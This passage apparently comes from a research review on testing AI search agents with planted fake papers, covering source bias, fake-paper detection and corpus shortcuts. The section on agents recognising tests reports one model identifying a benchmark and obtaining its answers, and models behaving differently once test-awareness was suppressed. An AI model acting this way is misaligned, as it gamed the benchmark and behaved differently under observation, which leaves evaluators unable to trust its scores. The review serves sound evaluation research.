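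The effect of adding sources varies between tests of search agents. In Chen and colleagues' test, repeating one institution's page had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but increasing the number of apparently independent sources from one to three raised its endorsement of a promoted brand from 39% to 77%. In Zhu and colleagues' test, extra documents had little effect after the first. The brands in Chen and colleagues' test had to compete with familiar ones, so additional support could still make a difference. A planted paper that answers an obscure technical question may have no direct competitor, so one may be enough.

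Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant but opposite to the one the model had shown when choosing between facts. An evaluator therefore can't find out which sources influence an agent just by asking it to rate them.

### Why an older study found that style hardly mattered

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reached a different conclusion about style. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with paragraphs from real web pages. A model read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then answered the question. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude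 Instant, all long superseded.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Changing the style by adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the sentence contained no evidence.

The models have changed since then, but the design of the two experiments could account for much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues' documents were all written to answer the agent's question, so relevance varied little and the effects of other features were easier to detect. Wan and colleagues used text from the web, which varied a lot in relevance. They also left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so a model usually had little sign of who had published a paragraph. Their edits were also modest, and a few references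 in a 365-word paragraph are a weaker signal than a full paper with methods, results and a discussion.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Agents may first favour documents that seem to answer the question, then favour those that look more like papers or are longer. To test this, an evaluator would need to vary relevance, format and length independently in the same corpus.

### When trusting a journal is reasonable

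A journal's name is evidence if papers in that journal turn out to be right more often than papers elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the findings in journal A hold up and 50% of those in journal B do. A paper in A reports that trehalose protects dried yeast, a paper in B reports that it does not, and exactly one of them is right. If the agent knows nothing else, and the two papers' errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are

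$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5} = 4$$

or an 80% chance that A is right. Now the agent reads both papers. The one in A has no control group, while the one in B compares eight batches dried each way. If this contrast is ten times as likely when B is right as when A is right, the odds fall from 4 to 0.4, and the chance that A is right falls to 29%. The journal's reputation still counts, but the methods outweigh it. An agent that continues to side with A is using the name in place of judgment.

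Some of the preferences researchers have measured look reasonable. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave models papers with equivalent content under the names of different journals and conferences. Models chose the version from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. A medical journal's reputation matters little in computer vision, so the models were right to discount it. They were less sensible about the age of news outlets, often responding differently to the same age depending on whether it was given as a founding year or as a number of years.

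*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to testing whether a source's name can outweigh merit. The study covered 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that searched for products, hotels and scholarly papers. In each pair compared, one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the agent selected only one item, it chose the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects) if that item came from a source the model favoured and the better one came from a source it avoided. It chose the worse one 2% of the time if the sources were reversed.

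Those items differed in other ways too, so the source may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment isolated the source's effect by swapping the source labels on equally suitable items. In scholarly search, each model was between 8.8 and 21.4 percentage points more likely to select the same item when it had a favoured label.

Agents sometimes used the source to fill in missing facts. If a product had no listed price, an agent might reasonably choose it because its shop was usually cheap. But when Song and colleagues gave both products the same acceptable price, agents often still preferred the favoured shop's product. Qwen3.5-27B had chosen that product 96.4% of the time, and adding the price reduced this by only 2.8 percentage points. The largest reduction was 28.3 points, in the older Tulu-3-8B.

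Song and colleagues also showed how training could create such a habit. They trained small models to choose the better of two products, using data in which a made-up shop supplied the better one 80% of the time. The models still chose that shop in 70–75% of pairs where both products were equally good. A model trained on scientific writing could learn to favor famous journals in the same way.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) found that a journal's prestige made little difference. The study attached citations to true and false claims and varied the standing of the journal. Across seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the error rate differed by less than four points between levels of prestige, with no consistent direction. Having a citation at all mattered more. Attaching a made-up one to a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 points.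 These models saw one claim with one citation, whereas Khan's and Song's models had to choose between sources, which may give prestige more influence.

The clearest evidence that models trust a source over their own judgment comes from questions they can already answer correctly. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer made seven of eight models abandon between 45% and 88% of their correct trivia answers. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models defer more as the endorser's stated expertise rises, whether the endorsed answer is right or wrong. This greater deference also led models to abandon correct answers and become more confident in the wrong ones, though deferring more to experts would be reasonable on a hard question.

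A planted-literature test can measure how much an agent relies on a journal's reputation when judging a study. The evaluator writes one sound yeast study and one flawed one, then runs the task twice, swapping the names of a better and a weaker journal between them. In a further version, the evaluator removes the methods from both studies. A reasonable agent follows the sound study under either journal's name when it can compare the methods, and follows the better journal when it can't.

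The evaluator should also record whether the agent checks that the source is genuine. A real institution's reputation is evidence because the institution has a track record and something to lose. A web page that only uses the name "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" has neither, and an agent can find that out by searching for the centre and its publications.

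## Can agents spot planted papers without judging the science?

An agent has good reason to doubt a paper if it searches for the paper's institution and finds no trace of it. But if every planted paper in a corpus comes from an invented institution and every true paper comes from a real one, the institution becomes a shortcut that lets the agent find all the planted papers without assessing the science. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether an agent used this shortcut, because an agent that only looks up institutions can score as well as one that checks control groups.

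### Fair clues and artefacts

Some shortcuts would also help someone investigating real fraud, while others exist only because of how the evaluator built the corpus. How strongly a feature suggests that a paper is false depends on how much more common it is among false papers than among true ones. Suppose that, in the real literature, 10% of false papers and 2% of true papers have authors with no other publications. The ratio is 5 to 1, so unknown authors are weak evidence of falsehood. If the evaluator invents authors for the planted papers and takes the true papers from established laboratories, the ratio in the corpus may be 100 to 1. An agent that treats unknown authors as near-proof of fraud will do very well on this test but badly on the real literature.

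| Clue | What it may mean in real literature | Why it may identify a planted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled technical terms | Someone disguised copied text | The generator made mistakes that journals would have corrected |
| Implausible tables | Someone invented or miscopied the numbers | A language model made up the numbers |
| A DOI (a paper's permanent online code) that leads nowhere | A typing error, or a paper that nobody published | The evaluator never registered one |
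| No citations | The paper is new or obscure | Nobody could cite a paper invented last week |
| Unknown authors | Usually that they are new to research | The evaluator invented them |
| Machine-like prose or a uniform structure | The authors used a language model | Only the planted papers came from one |
| An odd date or file name | Very little | The evaluator created the files separately |
| The only direct answer to the question | Very little | The evaluator wrote the paper for the question |

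Garbled terms are among the fairest of these clues. Companies that sell fake papers sometimes copy real ones and run them through paraphrasing software, which can turn "random forest" into "arbitrary timberland". *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches the literature for such phrases. A person then checks each paper it flags.

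Looking up a DOI often won't expose a false paper, because those that appeared in journals generally have working DOIs. Lookups are better at catching references to papers that don't exist, and often do. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 4,000 such references in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Lookups don't catch a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) also found that some of the 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference had working identifiers that led to a different paper. Because published studies can contain bad references, an agent that rejected every study with one would probably reject some sound studies.

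*DRNOISE* avoids one artefact by giving its documents neutral file names. Most other artefacts take more work to remove, and it helps to know first what fake papers look like outside of tests.

### Fake papers in a real journal

In *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology*, Wittau and Seifert (2023) compared 12 papers that the journal had retracted for data manipulation with 733 others it published between 2017 and 2022. They looked only at metadata, which is information about a paper rather than its content.

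| Feature | 12 fake papers | 733 other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from submission to publication | 125.9 days | 129.8 days |
| At least one author with an ORCID (a researcher's ID number) | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| Citations per year | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Online accesses per year | 289.3 | 250.5 |
| Only commercial email addresses (minimum estimate) | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| References to papers since retracted | 2.6 | 0.1 |
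| References to predatory journals | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Authors in China | 91.7% | 18.1% |

The fake papers looked ordinary on the first four features, and the features that did differ would have made poor filters. Rejecting every paper with only commercial email addresses would have removed eight fakes and 270 other papers, a precision of 3%. Rejecting every paper from China would have removed 11 fakes and 133 others, and would have been unfair to honest researchers there. These two features may not be independent, since the fake papers' commercial addresses came mainly from two Chinese email services.

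The retracted references look more promising, but Wittau and Seifert checked them in 2023, after many of the retractions had happened. A reader in 2019 might have seen nothing wrong with the same reference list. The sample is also only 12 papers, 11 of which appeared within about a year, so a few paper-selling companies may account for most of the pattern.

These fakes had passed peer review and been cited like any other paper. A planted study with a dead DOI, untraceable authors and no citations is much easier to spot, even if its science is equally bad.

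### Writing style

Fraudulent researchers seem to write a little differently from honest ones. David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock compared 253 papers retracted for fraud with 253 others. Using five signs of obscure writing, such as jargon and low readability, they told the two groups apart with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Braud and Søgaard (2017), in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, reached 76.0% on the same papers using word sequences and fragments of sentence structure. They suspected that some of the technical words their model relied on reflected the topics of these papers rather than fraud.

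A larger replication had similar results. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, matched 800 fraudulent papers with 800 others from the same journals and years. The five signs gave 60.7% accuracy, and the best of several models reached 75.6%. Fraudulent papers were easier to read than honest ones, the reverse of the earlier finding. Markowitz considers these methods too weak to identify fraud in practice. For example, one of the models caught 75.1% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32.0% of the others. If 2% of papers were fraudulent, only about one in 22 of its flags would be right.

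Style is a much stronger clue when a language model writes the false papers and people write the true ones. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector on 50 abstracts from an early version of ChatGPT. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would score a randomly chosen generated abstract above a randomly chosen real one 94% of the time. Human reviewers caught 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. Other early results varied by subject. Hamed and Wu (2024), in *Detection of ChatGPT fake science with the xFakeSci learning algorithm*, caught 41 of 50 generated abstracts about cancer but only 25 of 50 about depression.

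Current detectors of AI-written text can be nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which model wrote it. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

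A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company usually caught more than 85% of a newer model's rewrites, but only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

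Deliberately disguising AI-written text also helps it evade detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram missed 13.5% of AI-written versions of recent abstracts and GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed 38.4%. After a further rewrite to make the text seem human, both missed about 96%.

An evaluator therefore can't assume that style is no longer a shortcut just because a commercial detector flags nothing in the corpus. If all the planted papers come from one model, they may still share traces that a detector trained on that model's output would catch almost every time. Some of these traces are as trivial as punctuation. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, the human-written abstracts had straight quotation marks and double hyphens, while the models produced curved quotation marks and proper dashes. The researchers converted everything to the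 plain forms, which changed 46.2% of the rewrites, so that their detectors couldn't rely on punctuation.

Those rewrites were also all based on real papers, so a detector that flags them is detecting machine writing rather than false results. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that researchers used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. An agent that learned to reject machine-like prose would therefore reject a lot of real science.

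### Tables with invented numbers

Invented data might be a fairer clue than style, because a real experiment constrains its numbers in ways that a language model may fail to imitate. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested this in *TAB-AUDIT* by trying to identify fabricated papers from their tables alone.

The researchers collected 1,012 human-written papers and had GPT-4o write 976 fabricated ones. To stop a detector from telling the two groups apart by subject, format or date, they used only experimental papers on natural language processing, all posted online within the month before collection. They gave GPT-4o abstracts of related recent papers and a template with the usual sections and results tables. They also held out a separate set with 197 papers fabricated by GPT-5.2, to test whether a detector trained on one generator would work on another.

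Their main idea was that a language model copies the layout of a scientific table better than it invents the contents. They split each table into a skeleton $s$, containing the headings and row labels with the numbers masked, and its digits $d$. Another language model then measured the perplexity of each part, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. The mismatch score is based on the difference:

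$$z = \text{PPL}(d) - \text{PPL}(s), \qquad f = \text{sign}(z)\,\log(1+|z|)$$

A high score means the numbers are surprising compared with the headings around them. Huang and colleagues combined this score with the table's shape and simple patterns in its numbers.

| Information available to the detector | AUROC on GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|
| Mismatch score alone | 0.64–0.79 |
| Digit patterns and decimal places alone | 0.950 |
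| Table shape alone | 0.963 |
| Everything combined | 0.987 |

The combined detector caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers while wrongly flagging about 5% of the human-written ones. But a detector that used only the tables' shape, such as the number of rows and columns, did nearly as well. Detectors could still tell the papers apart by formatting, even though the researchers had matched them on field, format and date.

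Some of the number patterns may also come from the shape of the tables. On average, 42% of the columns in GPT-4o's tables rose or fell without interruption, compared with 19% in human-written tables. This could be a fair clue, because real results are rarely so tidy, but GPT-4o's columns would also look tidier if its tables were shorter, even with real data in them. Three different numbers in random order have a one in three chance of rising or falling throughout, and four have a one in twelve chance.

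The experiment doesn't include real results written up by GPT-4o, so it can't separate the effect of invented numbers from that of a language model's layout habits. The results on papers from GPT-5.2, a newer generator, suggest that these habits matter a lot. The AUROC fell to 0.883, and the share of papers caught at about the same false alarm rate fell from 93.3% to 21.8%.

People don't find these clues obvious. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables had an AUROC of only 0.66. An agent might miss the clues too, but it could write a program to look for them.

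Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL conferences, and it flagged 17. They had set the threshold to flag 5% of human-written papers, or about 73 in a set this size, so 17 flags are no evidence of fraud. The researchers treat the flagged papers only as ones to check by hand.

### Auditing a corpus

An evaluator can look for shortcuts before testing any agent. They can start by training a classifier to find the planted papers from style or metadata alone, such as word frequencies, sentence lengths, table sizes, dates and citation counts. The evaluator trains it on some corpora and tests it on others, keeping each true paper and any altered version on the same side of the split. If the classifier does much better than chance, the corpus contains a shortcut.

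This doesn't show that an agent uses the shortcut, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the agent has none. A classifier's failure to spot planted papers doesn't prove that the corpus is clean, either. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, four publicly available detectors missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites, while detectors trained for the purpose caught nearly all of them.

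A check closer to the agent's situation is to show a model ten papers and ask which one is planted. The evaluator must first remove the methods, the results, and any title or abstract that states the finding. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so a model that succeeds 40% of the time must be using something other than the evidence. It may recognise the nine published papers from its training and choose the one it has never seen.

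Evaluators can deal with many of these traces by using rewritten controls, which are true studies passed through the same generator, template and formatting as the planted ones. They then check that the rewriting hasn't changed the studies' numbers or conclusions. Changing only the punctuation or vocabulary isn't enough, because *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) found that people also use the structure of an introduction's argument to judge whether a machine wrote it.

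If $R$ is the share of studies an agent rejects, the controls make it possible to calculate two differences:

$$\text{distrust of style} = R_{\text{true, rewritten}} - R_{\text{true, original}}$$

$$\text{discrimination} = R_{\text{false, generated}} - R_{\text{true, rewritten}}$$

If an agent rejects rewritten true studies more often than the originals, it is reacting to something the generator introduced. An agent that rejects false studies more often than rewritten true ones must be using a difference that the rewriting didn't remove, which may be the science itself.

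Identifiers need similar treatment. The evaluator can give the agent a local registry in which every DOI, including those of the planted papers, leads to the right page. This is better than removing all DOIs and author names, which would leave the agent unable to check sources. Publication dates should come from the same range for true and false studies.

Planted papers also need a plausible citation record. In the pharmacology journal, fake papers and other papers both received about two citations a year, so a few later documents in the corpus should cite each planted study. They should cite it only for background or a method, because if they repeat its false conclusion, the evaluator has planted several false documents instead of one.

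Finally, the evaluator should have two or more models write up the same false findings. If an agent rejects 90% of one model's versions and 50% of another's, its performance depends heavily on which model wrote them. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, the AUROC on GPT-5.2's papers ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the training papers and which measured the perplexity.

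Removing the differences between planted and real papers can go too far. Checking whether a paper's authors exist is part of good research, but an agent gets no credit for it if every such check succeeds. The evaluator can keep a second version of the corpus in which fair clues, such as nonexistent authors, appear about as often as they do in real literature, and report both scores.

### When detection falls from 90% to 60%

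Suppose an evaluator builds 100 corpora about dried yeast, each with one planted study, and an agent rejects 90 of the 100 planted studies. The evaluator then adds rewritten controls, neutral identifiers and citation records, and the agent rejects only 60. These are the invented results:

| Measure | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| False studies rejected | 90% | 60% |
| True studies rejected, original text | 5% | 5% |
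| True studies rejected, rewritten text | not tested | 15% |
| Planted study picked from a pair, methods and results removed | 88% | 53% |

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 planted studies in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 to 41 percentage points. The original score must have depended partly on something the controls changed.

The agent can still distinguish false studies from true ones, rejecting 60% of the false studies and 15% of the rewritten true ones. It rejects rewritten true studies ten points more often than the originals, which suggests that it distrusts the generator's style. The 53% in the last row is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two papers, so titles and outlines no longer identify the planted studies. The agent is therefore probably using the methods and results, though it might be relying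 on an artefact within them, such as unnaturally tidy numbers.

An agent may take a shortcut when one is available and do the work when it isn't, so we can't conclude that a third of the original 90 detections involved no scientific judgment. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. A multi-agent version of the model had reached 11 answers by unintended means. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, the system still got eight right.

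The 30-point fall may also exaggerate the problem. If the agent used to reject some planted studies because their DOIs didn't resolve, the new registry removed a legitimate reason to doubt them. Adding the controls one at a time would show how much of the fall comes from removing stylistic cues and how much from removing checks that a good researcher would make.

### Agents that recognise the test

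An agent may detect that it is being tested even if nothing marks the paper as planted. The question might be oddly precise, or the documents might conflict too neatly. If the agent then checks sources it would normally trust, its score will overstate how careful it is in ordinary use.

Models have noticed planted text before. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted an out-of-place passage in a retrieval test "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". More recently, Claude Opus 4.6 became suspicious of a BrowseComp question's unusual structure, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

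In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models. An agent in the middle of a task would probably be worse at noticing a test, because nobody asks it to look for one.

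How test-like a real conversation seemed also depended on which model had written the replies. The model explained 11.25% of the variation, and all the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic. The experiment used chats and coding sessions rather than papers, but it gives evaluators another reason to use more than one generator.

Models seldom write that a task might be a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. The average was 2.7% when the user supplied a cue that might sway the answer and 0.9% when a tool supplied it. This is mildly reassuring for planted-literature tests, where the false paper arrives through a search tool, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

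Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed such statements in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model sometimes behaved worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator withheld its assessment of a model because the model too often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. These cases concern safety and misconduct, and they don't show whether an agent that recognises a test weighs scientific papers more carefully.

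An evaluator can read the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides a scale from 1 to 7 for this. Only remarks that connect the situation to a test count, so "this paper looks fabricated" wouldn't qualify. Comparing runs with and without such remarks can mislead, though, because a badly faked paper may prompt the agent both to make the remark and to reject the paper.

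A better experiment keeps the corpus the same and changes the request. In one version, a user explains why they need to know about dried yeast, and in the other, the question reads like an exam. If the exam version raises the detection rate without raising false rejections, the agent is judging more carefully because it expects a test.

Each corpus should also get a fresh session. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes AI characters that grew more aware of being tested as they answered a long series of questions in one conversation. The researchers ran each question only once per character, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement, but starting a new session takes very little effort.

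## What if studies conflict and none is fabricated?

Nearly every corpus described so far contains a false document, so when two sources disagree, an agent does well by working out which one to reject. In biology, two sound studies can also disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts between documents into six types, only one of which is misinformation. The others include facts that changed over time, accounts at different levels of detail and ambiguous questions.

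### Mice, cells and laboratories

Some conflicts disappear once the reader knows which animals each laboratory used. *Mouse strain differences in SSRI sensitivity correlate with serotonin transporter binding* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested antidepressants in two common strains of laboratory mice by measuring how long the mice stayed immobile in two standard tests. Less immobility suggests that the drug is working. Citalopram reduced immobility in DBA/2J mice but had no effect in C57BL/6J mice, even at the highest dose. Fluoxetine did roughly the reverse. Both drugs act on a protein that transports serotonin, and citalopram bound to this protein several hundred times more tightly in DBA/2J mice. Two accurate papers on citalopram would therefore reach opposite conclusions if each tested a different one of these strains.

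Mouse strain doesn't explain every conflict about these drugs, though. *Convergent Evidence from Mouse and Human Studies* reports that fluoxetine had no effect on B6 mice, the family that includes C57BL/6J, in one of the same tests. Both experiments had about ten mice per group, so chance may explain the conflicting results as well as any condition does. The results section of Jin and colleagues' paper reports that fluoxetine had no effect in DBA/2J mice, but its discussion section describes a response to the highest dose. An agent that took every inconsistency as a sign of fabrication would reject a useful paper.

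Laboratories can get opposite results even when they follow the same protocol. *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues, 2022) compared two mouse strains in three laboratories. In an unfamiliar cage, C57BL/6J mice reared up less often than the other strain in one laboratory, more often in another and about equally often in the third. Across ten measures, the laboratory typically accounted for 25% of the variation in results and the experimenter for 5%. Another 47% came from unexplained differences between individual mice.

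With cells, much depends on what the researchers measure and when. Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, had five research centres test eight cancer drugs on identical stocks of human breast cells. The centres' first estimates of drug potency differed by up to 200-fold. Differences in measurement and image analysis explained some of the disagreement between centres, and follow-up experiments showed that exposure time and dose range can also change a result:

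- One centre measured ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, instead of counting the cells. The two methods nearly agreed on the maximum effect of neratinib but disagreed widely on that of palbociclib, because a drug that changes the size of cells also changes how much ATP each one holds.
- Image-analysis software at another centre counted some dead cells as living.
- The measured effect of neratinib ranged from none to a complete halt in growth over 50 hours, while that of etoposide stayed nearly constant.
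- Dasatinib seemed to reach its maximum effect within the original dose range, but cell numbers fell when the researchers tried higher doses. The five centres all used the same doses, so this didn't contribute to their disagreement, but it could make separate studies disagree.

Niepel and colleagues had also expected genetic differences between stocks of the cells to matter, but found that they had little effect. A plausible explanation for a conflict can therefore be wrong. Specialists also sometimes disagree about why results conflict. Two large databases of how cancer cells respond to drugs give inconsistent results. *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies* found closer agreement between datasets that used the same assay, but it also describes an experiment at Genentech in which changing the assay made little difference.

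### Chance and selective publication

Two identical studies of a treatment that works can disagree by chance. If each has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, one will detect it and the other will miss it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With smaller samples that give each study a 50% chance, this happens half the time. Because the studies used the same method, an agent that attributes the conflict to a difference in method has made up that difference.

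Journals and researchers then decide which results readers see. Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies*, estimated that selective publication exaggerated the benefits of stroke treatments in animals by about 30%. *Systematic reviews and meta-analysis of preclinical studies* adds that only 2% of the 525 publications reported no significant effect, and that including an estimated 200 missing studies lowered the average benefit from 30.1% to 23.3%. The researchers inferred the missing studies from a lopsided pattern in the published results, and such a pattern can have other causes.

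An agent that reads more of a skewed literature may become more confident in the wrong answer. Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, model a treatment that does nothing but for which a majority of published papers, a share $\tfrac{1}{2}+b$, report a benefit. If an agent reads $t$ papers and sides with the majority, its chance of wrongly concluding that the treatment works is approximately

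$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b\sqrt{t}}{\sqrt{(\tfrac12+b)(\tfrac12-b)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If 60% of papers are positive, the agent is wrong about 82% of the time after 20 papers and 98% of the time after 100.

Suppose a treatment is useless, 2.5% of studies find a significant benefit by chance, and journals publish all of these. Positive papers would then make up 60% of the literature only if journals published fewer than 2% of the other studies, which is a strong assumption. Selective analysis would make that 60% easier to reach, because it creates more false positives.

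Sun and Guo also tested a search system on 140 medical questions that Cochrane reviews had answered, half of them about treatments with no effect. When they raised the limit on retrieval steps from three to 20, the system's accuracy on the no-effect questions fell from 47.1% to 40.0%, a difference of only five questions out of 70. Stopping the search once the system's conclusion had settled raised accuracy to 60.0%. In *DRNOISE*, by contrast, GPT-5.4 did badly partly because it stopped searching too soon. A fixed rule about how long to search can't suit both situations, and an agent would do better to weigh the size of each study and look for unpublished results.

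### The wrong habit

If every test question has one false study, agents that treat disagreement as a sign of falsehood will get the best scores. Developers who train or select agents on such tests will encourage that habit. In *DRNOISE*, the conflict is always between a true and a false answer, so an agent can score perfectly without concluding that both sources are right. If the same agent reads that citalopram works in one strain of mice but not in another, it may reject a sound paper and give an answer that is wrong for one of the strains.

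An evaluator can instead ask what kind of conflict the agent has found. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a prompt with five options: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. These categories are still broad for science. "Conflicting research outcomes" covers both a difference between mouse strains and an unlucky sample, so a good answer about citalopram has to name the strains.

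### When a contradiction becomes laboratory prose

Before an agent can decide which of two findings to believe, it has to work out whether they are comparable. In September 2026, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome tested this step in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, using a logic puzzle they rewrote as biology.

In a small version of the puzzle, laboratories A, B and C have each run some of the same experiments. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in a laboratory's records, so that every increase appears as a decrease and vice versa. Let $x_A$ be 0 if A's records are intact and 1 if they are reversed, and define $x_B$ and $x_C$ in the same way. If A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both sets of records are intact or both are reversed. If they report opposite directions, exactly one set is reversed. The operation XOR, written $\oplus$,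 expresses this: it gives 0 when two values are equal and 1 when they differ. Suppose A agrees with B, B agrees with C, and A disagrees with C:

$$x_A \oplus x_B = 0, \qquad x_B \oplus x_C = 0, \qquad x_A \oplus x_C = 1$$

No assignment satisfies all three constraints, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. If all three sets of records are intact, for example, only the last constraint fails. Six of the eight possible assignments satisfy two constraints and the other two satisfy none, so the puzzle has no single best answer.

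The real test had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints: 22 came from shared experiments, and two were statements about whether a particular laboratory's records were intact. The researchers scored all 4,096 possible assignments for each puzzle and kept only puzzles in which one assignment satisfied 23 constraints, one satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21. A model had to classify all 12 laboratories correctly to get credit.

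The researchers turned a puzzle into a biology problem by replacing each of the 22 shared experiments with two short reports, one from each laboratory. For example, one laboratory reports that a treatment reduced the activity of an immune gene after six hours, and the other describes the same experiment in different words. The model received all 44 reports and had to match the ones that described the same experiment.

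In one version, the runner-up fitted conventional biology much better than the best-supported answer. The researchers then removed this advantage by reversing both laboratories' reports of selected experiments. If one had reported an increase and the other a decrease, they swapped the two. This changed the biology but kept the logical constraint, because the laboratories still disagreed.

Each model attempted 48 puzzles in every version:

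| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol: best-supported answer | Claude Opus 5: best-supported answer | Claude Opus 5: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 43 (90%) | 46 (96%) | 1 (2%) |
| Reports, biology favours the runner-up | 31 (65%) | 13 (27%) | 34 (71%) |
| Reports, biology favours neither | 37 (77%) | 38 (79%) | 1 (2%) |
| Biology favours the runner-up, with a request to formalise the problem | 42 (88%) | 21 (44%) | 27 (56%) |
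| The same, with a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 41 (85%) | 44 (92%) | 4 (8%) |

Opus 5 could solve the logic but usually chose the biologically expected answer when it had to extract the constraints from reports. Adding one sentence about the paired experiments more than doubled its score, even though the sentence didn't identify the pairs. Opus 5 probably had trouble seeing which reports to compare, or didn't treat the comparisons as important. The researchers saw only final answers, so they couldn't tell which. Neither removing the biological preference nor adding the sentence made a statistically significant difference for Sol.

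Claude Sonnet 5 showed the most extreme pattern, solving 44 of the 48 puzzles when the constraints were stated directly but none when biology favoured the runner-up. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, also did worse when biology favoured the runner-up, but they solved only 35 of the direct puzzles, so their results are harder to interpret.

Preferring the expected biology can be reasonable. The runner-up agreed with conventional expectations in 15 to 21 more reports, or roughly eight to ten more experiments. If such expectations are right 70% of the time and independent of one another, eight extra matches favour the runner-up by about 900 to 1 $((0.7/0.3)^8)$. In real research, that could easily outweigh one more failed comparison between laboratories. But the prompts allowed only one inconsistent relation and the runner-up requires two, so it was wrong under the puzzle's rules.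 Zeevi and colleagues also caution against treating agreement with the constraints as better science.

The conventional directions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped write the experiments, and nobody checked them against real biology. Real studies are also rarely exact copies of each other, and there is no guarantee that only one comparison has gone wrong. The test is still a useful model for evaluators because it separates understanding what the reports imply from solving the resulting problem. A planted-literature test could do the same by asking an agent to list the studies it considers comparable before it answers.

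### Labelling real disagreements

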